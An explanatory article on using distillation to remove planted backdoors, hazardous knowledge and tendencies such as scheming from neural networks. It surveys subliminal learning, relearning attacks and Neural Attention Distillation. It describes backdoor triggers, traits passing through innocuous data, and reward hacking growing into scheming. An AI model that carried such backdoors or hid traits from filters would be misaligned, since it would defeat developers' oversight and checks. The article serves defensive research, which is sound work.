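# Distilling a model onto restricted data to remove backdoors and hazardous capabilities

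## Distillation and what it means to remove a capability

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make a smaller model that costs less to run. Some researchers want to use it to copy a model's useful abilities while leaving out anything unwanted, such as a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted, knowledge of how to build weapons, or a tendency to deceive. This might be possible because the student learns from a sample of the teacher's behaviour, and whoever runs the training picks the sample. How well it works depends partly on what counts as removing a capability, since a model can stop showing a capability and still have it.

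### Weights, probabilities and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, each time in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. Capabilities are hard to delete because nobody writes them into the weights by hand, and in general nobody can identify the weights that hold them.

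For every input, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The possible answers are classes, such as "cat" or "lorry", in an image classifier, and tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, in a language model. A language model writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

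Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large and varied body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as radiological images for a model meant to help in hospitals. People who could never afford to pretrain a model can afford a short fine-tuning run, and much of the worry about removed capabilities comes from this difference in cost.

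### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. They observed that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, a good classifier will give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities can therefore learn what the picture resembles, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

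Write $p(i \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to answer $i$ on input $x$, and $q(i \mid x)$ for the student's. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p(i \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(i \mid x)}{q(i \mid x)}$$

The inner sum is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence from teacher to student. It is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities agree and positive when they differ. The outer sum averages this divergence over the $N$ inputs in the transfer data, which consists of the inputs or teacher-written texts on which the student learns to imitate the teacher.

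Suppose the teacher looks at the BMW and the student, halfway through its training, has the right answer but the wrong idea of what the car resembles:

| Class | Teacher | Student | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 |
| Garbage truck | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.01) ≈ 0.198 |
| Carrot | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.09) ≈ −0.022 |

The divergence is about 0.176. Training on the label alone would give a loss of about 0.105 however the student divided the remaining 0.10, because that loss depends only on the student's 0.90 for "BMW". Distillation corrects the mistake because the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. That is 0 for "BMW", −0.08 for "garbage truck" and +0.08 for "carrot", so the next training step leaves the "BMW" logit unchanged, raises the one for "garbage truck" and lowers the one for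 "carrot".

A confident teacher may give its wrong answers probabilities of one in a million or less, too small to affect the student's loss much. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided all logits by a number above one, the temperature, before applying the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74.

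The divergence depends on the order of the two models in the formula. Forward divergence weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student gives very low probability to something the teacher often does. Reverse divergence weights by the student's probability instead. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) treats the forward version as the standard objective, though several recent methods for language models use the reverse version, often with better reported performance.

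The outer sum is the important part of the formula for removal. It has no term for an input that never occurs in the transfer data, so the loss doesn't depend on what the student does with that input. The support of the transfer data is the set of inputs that occur in it with non-negligible frequency. Training makes the student more like the teacher on these inputs, while its behaviour on other inputs depends on its initial weights and on how its training generalises.

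### Imitating probabilities or imitating text

Logit distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, as in the example above. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, so storing all the probabilities takes a lot of space. To save space, developers often keep only the largest few values at each position, as *Let the Data Decide* (2026) does. Training the student to match this truncated list still counts as logit distillation.

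In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has written and never receives the probabilities behind it. The idea goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which applied it to machine translation. Kim and Rush had a large teacher translate every sentence in the training set, searching for a translation to which it gave high probability, and then trained a small student on the results as though human translators had produced them. Today's developers more often sample text at random from the teacher's probabilities. Either way, the student gets very little of what the teacher computes. In Kim and Rush's measurements for German and English, the chosen translation accounted for 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, their best student lost little quality and ran ten times faster than the teacher.

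The choice between training on sampled text and training on logits affects what else the student can learn. Suppose a teacher gives an unwanted word a probability of one in a thousand at some point in a harmless text. Text sampled from the teacher will almost never contain the word at that point, but the full table of probabilities always includes its probability, which the student learns to reproduce. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, writing that sampled text passes on only the surface of the teacher's outputs, whereas logit distillation exposes the whole distribution at every position.

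Both methods are now routine. Mansurov and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among the model families whose developers used distillation to make or improve smaller models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) notes that training every member of a family from scratch takes a prohibitive amount of computing. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from a parent with 24 billion, using logit distillation with the forward divergence alone. Mistral used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the largest student scored 79.4% and the parent 81.0%.

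Mistral, however, built its students from the parent model's own weights. The engineers removed whole layers of the parent, shrank others, and then distilled into what was left. This saves computing, but it is less suited to removing a capability or backdoor, because the student starts with some of the weights that may contain it. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes such students from its proposals on the grounds that they would lose many of the safety benefits.

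### What developers want to remove

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, together with a trigger, the feature of the input that switches it on. For example, Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned language models to refuse with a fixed apology when a certain string, such as "BadMagic", appeared anywhere in the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and by clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that works well on ordinary inputs gives nobody a reason to look for the trigger. A defender wants to lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

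Hazardous knowledge usually gets into a model without anybody planting it. Pretraining text contains chemistry, virology and computer security, and a model that learns from all of it may learn things that would help someone build a weapon. A common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions that stand in for the truly dangerous ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used its biology and cybersecurity parts. Further training that is meant to take a chosen capability out of a finished model goes by the name of unlearning. It normally works from a forget set, which holds examples of the capability to be removed, and a retain set, which holds examples of what the model should still be able to do. In this line of work the two sets are samples of a capability, and they need not come from the text on which the model originally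 trained. (The word has another use in privacy law, where the goal is to erase the influence of particular records.)

Unwanted tendencies and goals are harder to specify. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that had to be trained on tasks where it could often reward hack, meaning that it could collect its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task properly. The fear is that this generalises into scheming, where a model works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. A trigger is a specific feature of the input and virology is a specific topic, but a disposition to scheme could in principle affect the model's behaviour on any input, or appear only on rare occasions that no tester thought of. This makes it hard to tell which transfer data would be free of it.

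### Suppression and removal

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it no longer answers questions about some pathogen. The knowledge may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there, with the fine-tuning only keeping it out of the answers. The developer can't tell which by asking ordinary questions, but can find out by training the model further. A capability is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but a little fine-tuning restores it, and removed if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

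*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case of suppression. An edit to a model's weights stopped it from reproducing a secret it had memorised, but did not erase the secret. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, could detect the secret perfectly throughout, and a single step of training on the secret raised the probability of the model reproducing it to above 90%. The suppression did withstand training on other text from the same domain, with the probability still below 0.3% after fifty steps.

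A relearning attack fine-tunes a model on forget data to see how quickly the capability returns. Any capable model can learn a new subject with enough training, so researchers compare the result with that of a data-filtered model, one trained from scratch on the same data minus everything related to the unwanted capability. Some papers call this model the oracle. An attacker can teach it the missing subject too, but has to start from the beginning. Removal in the strict sense requires only that the attacker have to do the same with the model being tested. Lee and colleagues note that building a data-filtered model is seldom practical for a large system, since it means finding all the offending text in the pretraining data and then paying for pretraining again.

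*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an intermediate state in which unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it, and it classes most gradient-based methods as suppression only. How much the distinction between suppression and removal matters depends on who can access the weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers and users can only send prompts, suppression may be a reasonable defence, though clever prompts sometimes get around it. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model to try to recover the suppressed capability. *DETER* (2026) uses the term tamper resistance for how difficult this recovery is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal of safeguards on open models as making the attacker's effort more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of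 fine-tuning.

The distinction applies less neatly to tendencies. A model trained not to scheme could be dangerous even if nobody tries to fine-tune it back into scheming, because the training may have taught it to behave well only on the inputs the developers used and left the disposition in place elsewhere. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning might likewise stop reward hacking on some tasks without removing the scheming that grew out of it.

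### Why distillation might achieve removal

The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the transfer data. The developer can choose that data so that the teacher does not show the unwanted behaviour on it.

According to Redwood Research, the developer could not have chosen better data to begin with because the original training had to use whatever produced a capable model, even if some of it also taught bad habits. That model can then easily produce demonstrations on almost any inputs, and the developer can throw out the bad ones before training the student. A student with fresh weights also starts without the teacher's hidden knowledge. This seems important because Lee and colleagues found that an existing model could match a data-filtered model's outputs almost perfectly and still relearn the missing capability much faster.

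Data that looks clean can still pass on a teacher's traits. Students sometimes acquire a trait from data with no visible relation to it, such as lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a preference passing even between models of different sizes and families.

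## What a student learns about cases its data leaves out

On inputs that its transfer data left out, a student's responses can range from unrelated to the teacher's to nearly identical. Experiments have produced both extremes. Much of the difference comes from the student's starting weights and from whether it learns to imitate the teacher's output probabilities or only the text the teacher generates.

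### The argument from support

If the transfer data never contains "BadMagic", the string at which the teacher refuses, then a student that also refuses at it and one that answers normally can have exactly the same loss. Which student training produces depends on the starting weights, on how the architecture links one input to another, and on which of the many solutions with the same loss the training procedure tends to find.

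The student's starting weights affect whether a backdoor survives distillation. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, its loss and gradient are both zero, so training changes nothing and the backdoor stays. A student with random weights would have to acquire this particular refusal, for this particular string, by accident, which seems very unlikely. This is the main reason to expect that distilling into fresh weights will remove a backdoor.

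The argument only works if the trigger is absent from the data, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't search for it. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one document per ten million, and the developer draws a million documents at random. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. One such document among a million may well be too little to teach the behaviour, so the risk from this route is probably lower than that. It grows with the amount of data, though. With ten million documents the chance of at least one occurrence is 63%. A trillion tokens, at a thousand tokens per document, would contain about a hundred triggered documents, and Mistral used at least that much text for its Ministral models.

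An attacker can choose a backdoor trigger so unusual that the distillation data will not contain it by accident, which helps the defender. Hazardous knowledge, however, is so common in ordinary text that excluding it takes deliberate filtering. For a tendency such as scheming, nobody can calculate how likely the data is to include relevant cases.

The argument also has a gap, because the same weights produce the student's answers to all inputs. Every training step that fits the student to the teacher on harmless text also changes its answers to other inputs, and may move them towards the teacher's.

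### A student that never saw a 3

In their original experiments on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer data before distilling their large network into a smaller one. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. It therefore recognised about 87% of the 3s, even though it had seen none during distillation.

Most of the remaining errors came from the student's bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to that class's logit whatever the image. The student had learned a bias that was much too low because the transfer data contained no 3s. Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, the value that gave the best results on the test set. Total errors fell to 109, with only 14 on 3s, so the student now classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly. Choosing the correction on the test set makes the result look slightly better than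 it should, but one constant can't encode what a 3 looks like. The student must have learned that through the images of other digits.

The student learned about the missing 3s from the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 it might be the other way round. The first 2 presumably has curves somewhat like those of a 3. At a temperature of 20, which they used in their main digit experiment, "3" gets about half as much probability as "2" on the first image, and "7" gets about a third as much. The student has to match the teacher's probability for "3" on every image in the transfer data, and from these probabilities it can learn which strokes make a shape look like a 3. If it had trained only on the teacher's top answer for each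 image, it would almost never have seen the label "3".

In a harsher version of the experiment, the transfer data contained only 7s and 8s. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test images, so it got more than half right despite having seen only two of the ten digits. When the researchers lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, its error rate fell to 13.2%.

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a capability, because someone with access to the weights could restore nearly all of the missing skill by editing one number, without any training data. However, digits make this kind of leak easier, because they share strokes and because "3" is one of the ten answers the student must score on every image. A backdoor may leak less, since its trigger string need not resemble anything in ordinary text.

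A student can also learn about held-out cases that no pattern connects to its training data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on points with random labels, which the teachers could only memorise. In a small example with three classes, they distilled the teacher's probabilities on 60% of the points and tested the student on the other 40%. It got about 50% of these right, while a student trained on the plain labels got about 30%, no better than guessing. In another experiment, small transformers (the architecture behind language models) had memorised a table of sums without learning the rule for adding. With enough of the table to train on, students recovered the held-out memorised sums perfectly.

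A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher's logit is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the student learns that it equals 5 on the input (1, 1) and 1 on the input (1, −1). Only $w_1=3$ and $w_2=2$ fit both values, so a student of the same form will also match the teacher's logit of 30 on (10, 0), although its training data included no input like that. In general, a linear teacher's logits on $d$ linearly independent inputs determine all $d$ of its weights. Behrens and Zdeborová found a similar jump in networks with one hidden layer, where the student's accuracy on the held-out points rose suddenly once it had enough data to identify the teacher.

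The leak depended strongly on temperature. At a temperature of 10, the students of the memorising transformers copied their teachers' functions, including the failure to generalise. At 0.1, where the teacher's probabilities are close to plain labels, a student's performance did not depend on its teacher.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

The student in these experiments had at least one output for the thing left out, but in subliminal learning a student picks up a trait that isn't visible anywhere in its data. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*.

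*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers give the teacher a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the sequence. They discard replies containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the system prompt, on about 10,000 of the rest. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that students often named the teacher's animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it appeared for only four animals.

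In a later replication with 100,000 number sequences, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, asked students which animal they loved. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher told to *hate* cats named a cat in 39%. These students seem to have picked up the topic of cats more than any feeling about them. The feeling mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it.

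Lists of numbers can carry information about the teacher's system prompt because a model with a different prompt assigns slightly different probabilities to the next number, and these differences add up over thousands of sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) showed that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, no other system prompt fits the teacher's numbers as well as the one that produced them. This follows because a model's expected loss under a given prompt equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two distributions agree.

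They also found that the signal is strong enough to use in practice. The average loss on the numbers was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the original one. They searched for prompts that lowered the loss, and in 18 of 20 attempts they recovered one that named the right animal. The search sometimes worked on data from which students had learned no preference, so data can carry a trait even when a student trained on it doesn't pick it up.

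### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to analyse. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated that experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network takes an image of a digit and has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images, labels or digit scores from the teacher. The student's accuracy on real digits averaged 55.28%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

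This works because the ordinary and auxiliary outputs share the network's hidden layers. Learning to classify digits changes those layers, which changes the auxiliary outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small step of imitation on any inputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

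The proof needs only a linear approximation. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the ingredients used here. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta_T$ the change that training made to the teacher. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the outputs that the student has to match on an input $x$, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If the teacher's change was small, its outputs on $x$ moved by approximately

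$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T)-f(x;\theta_0)\approx J\,\Delta_T.$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, that step is

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T)-f(x;\theta_0)\big)\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T.$$

Its inner product with the teacher's change is therefore

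$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

since a squared length can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on $x$ unchanged, to this approximation.

For example, suppose the network has two weights and training changed the teacher's by $(3, 4)$. On one noise image, the output depends only on the first weight, so $J=(1,0)$. The student's step is $\eta(3,0)$, so it learns about the teacher's change to the first weight but nothing about the change to the second. On an image with $J=(1,-1)$, the step is $\eta(-1,1)$. This moves the first weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the step's inner product with the teacher's change is still positive, at $\eta(-3+4)=\eta$.

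The same result applies to the teacher's skill. If the teacher's change was one gradient step on its own loss, the student's step has a non-negative component in the same direction. A small enough step will therefore lower the teacher's loss or leave it roughly unchanged, even though the student is never trained on the data used to compute that loss.

Both calculations use the same matrix $J$ because the student and teacher start from the same weights. If the student began from other weights, the difference in outputs would mostly reflect the different starting points, and the derivatives that turn that difference into a step would also change. The product would then no longer be a square and could have either sign.

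The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands, so Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment between the student's training gradient and the gradient that would improve its digit recognition. The alignment was positive on 78% of steps but weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). It still accounted for nearly the whole effect. When they removed the shared component from each step, the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%.

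Li and colleagues explain that noise images teach the student more than real pictures do because noise activates all parts of the hidden layers, whereas structured images may miss the parts that matter for the task. Data completely unrelated to a capability can therefore still transfer it efficiently.

### Teachers and students from different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The theorem gives a condition under which transfer must occur, but doesn't rule out transfer when that condition isn't met. Many researchers nonetheless came to believe from these two results that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. If they were right, starting the student from fresh weights would solve the removal problem completely.

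*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the most careful test so far. Its main experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 160 million parameters, that differ in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers trained their own. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the numbers under many settings. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and how much those students gained over their matched controls.

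| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
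| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so the typical student gained even less than 0.8 points when starting weights and data order both differed. But chance can't explain why 5,010 students in that group beat every control, since random relabelling of the students would have produced more than 586 only one time in twenty. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, though they make it far stronger in Pythia.

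The results were less clear for OLMo, an open model family with a different architecture. The median gain was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.5 points when both starting weights and pretraining text differed, and 2.1 points when models shared starting weights but not pretraining text. Perhaps long pretraining on similar text gives models some of the same internal associations whatever their starting weights, though the experiments don't establish this.

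The danger is probably lower in an ordinary distillation run than in these experiments. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Animal preferences are also a simple trait, and most of the models were tiny by current standards.

In logit distillation, filtering the text does little good if the student still learns from the teacher's probabilities for the unwanted words. In a further set of experiments, the students wrote ordinary text, the researchers screened it for mentions of the animal, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities at every position. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the closest comparisons pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. Much of the preference passed through the probabilities of the animal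 words. A teacher that favoured bears put bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer within the same model dropped sharply but didn't disappear, while almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one.

Transfer in these logit experiments also differed by direction. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A developer who finds that one student lacks its teacher's unwanted trait therefore can't assume that the teacher's other students will lack it too.

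### Skills as well as preferences

A preference for owls is so simple that a model can acquire one from a single sentence in its prompt. Dangerous capabilities take much more learning, and until recently it was reasonable to think that a student couldn't acquire them from data that leaves them out.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a skill that no language model could already have. They created a 420-parameter neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. They fine-tuned the teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs. The teacher reached an $R^2$ of 0.92, which is the share of the variation in the outputs that its predictions account for (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

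The teacher then produced 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. The researchers discarded any that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. The student, a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, again excluding digits and task words. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.38.

For comparison, a simple linear formula fitted to the original examples reaches 0.27, so the student's knowledge of the network was real but modest. The effect was weaker with two other random networks, but the student had still learned part of an arbitrary function from lists of words. When the researchers trained another student on the same texts without the probabilities, its $R^2$ was 0.00. This student did learn the answer format, since all its answers had the required four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of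 the original model's.

Training on sampled text was enough to improve a skill the student already had in a weak form. The researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of about a dozen words. They then collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. The original model counted correctly 27.3% of the time, and a student trained on the teacher's answers 44.1%. The teacher and student were both trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small additions to them. When the researchers limited these additions to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

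The contrast between the two tasks suggests that sampled text can strengthen an existing ability much more easily than it can create a new one. If this holds for hazardous knowledge, a student that already knows some virology might get better at it by training on text that never mentions it. Nobody has yet shown this for virology or any similar subject.

Letter counting did not transfer to a different base model. Nemotron, a model of similar size from Nvidia, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at chess, both between copies of the same model.

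### What carries the trait

Researchers agree that the teacher's outputs contain a faint statistical trace of the trait, but disagree about what form the trace takes and how it leads the student to behave the same way.

One early proposal was that individual tokens carry the teacher's preference to the student. Zur, Loftus and colleagues found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become fonder of owls. Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer continues without these tokens, and traced it to a small number of positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) supports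 this, finding that five tokens per sequence carried, on average, about 67% of the measured signal for an owl preference and 71% for a tendency to give malicious answers.

The frequencies of the numbers may be enough for transfer in some models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* replaced every number in the data with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These scrambled lists retained between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier tests on larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The trace therefore seems to take different forms in different models, which will make it hard to filter out with a single rule.

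Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. A student trained on number sequences the teacher writes under this prompt learns a similar vector, because that is an easy way to reproduce the teacher's slightly altered choices. The vector then makes the student talk about cats when someone asks about animals. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The same vector has different side effects in different models, which would explain why a student learns so little of the preference from number sequences written by a different model.

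This account fits simple preferences well, and skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single vector to predict the random network as well as possible, and it matched their student on ordinary test inputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.39. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's $R^2$ fell to 0.11, while the student's was 0.29. The student had evidently learned more than a single fixed vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a further complication. Students learned a recognisable vector when the teacher's preference came from an added vector, but not when it came from a system prompt.

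Hadley and Gultepe think that the connection between cats and particular numbers is an accident of the weights and has no basis in meaning. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the connection were based on meaning, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. They concluded that teacher and student must share starting weights to share these accidental connections. The Pythia results show that this conclusion is too strong, although accidental connections would explain why transfer fades so quickly between models.

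Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their LoRA experiments it was strongest with adapters of medium size, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One set of students named a wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Their title calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, which seems too strong, because the digit experiment doesn't use LoRA and the effect appeared in Pythia-160M when all the weights were trained. But the sensitivity to context matters for testing, because a student can show the trait under one system prompt and not under another.

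A tester could also miss what the student learned by testing only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 related traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how the student's probability for all 30 changed. In 75.3% of cases, the probability of some other trait, usually a closely related one, rose more than that of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

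## Erasing a backdoor from an image classifier by matching attention maps

A student with fresh weights needs enough data to learn its whole task from scratch. Someone who downloads an image classifier from an untrusted source may have only a few thousand images they know are clean, which is too few to train a good replacement. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) therefore kept the backdoored network and tried to train the backdoor out of it.

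This gives up the protection that fresh weights offer. The method relies instead on training the student to match a summary of the activity inside the teacher's layers, rather than the teacher's probabilities or text. A defender needs access to the internals of both networks to compute this summary.

### The procedure

Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, has three steps:

1. Collect a small set of clean images with correct labels. Li and colleagues mostly used 5% of the original training set.
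2. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on these images. The copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
3. Return to the original backdoored network, which is the student. Train it on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map records how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image. The method is for convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across the image. Each filter's responses form a grid of numbers called a channel. If a layer has $C$ channels $F_1,\dots,F_C$, its attention map is the sum of their squares at each position:

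$$A(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i|^2$$

This has nothing to do with the attention layers of a transformer, despite the name.

Suppose a layer of the student has two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid, and a clean image produces these values:

$$F_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Squaring and adding them gives the student's map $A_S$. Let the teacher's map for the same image be $A_T$:

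$$A_S=\begin{pmatrix}4+0&1+1\\0+4&4+4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\4&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_T=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matching loss compares the two maps after dividing each by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$L_{\text{NAD}}=\left\lVert\frac{A_T}{\lVert A_T\rVert_2}-\frac{A_S}{\lVert A_S\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The student's map has length $\sqrt{16+4+16+64}=10$ and the teacher's has length $\sqrt{16+4+4+1}=5$. The normalised maps are therefore

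$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.2\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for the student and}\ \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for the teacher,}$$

and the loss is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.2^2+0^2+0.6^2}\approx 0.75$. The student responds most strongly in the bottom right corner, which might be where the attacker puts the trigger, while the teacher responds most strongly in the top left. Training on this loss shifts the student's activity away from the corner. Because of the normalisation, only the relative strength of each position counts. Both maps have a 2 in the top right, for example, but that is a smaller part of the student's map, so the loss pushes it up.

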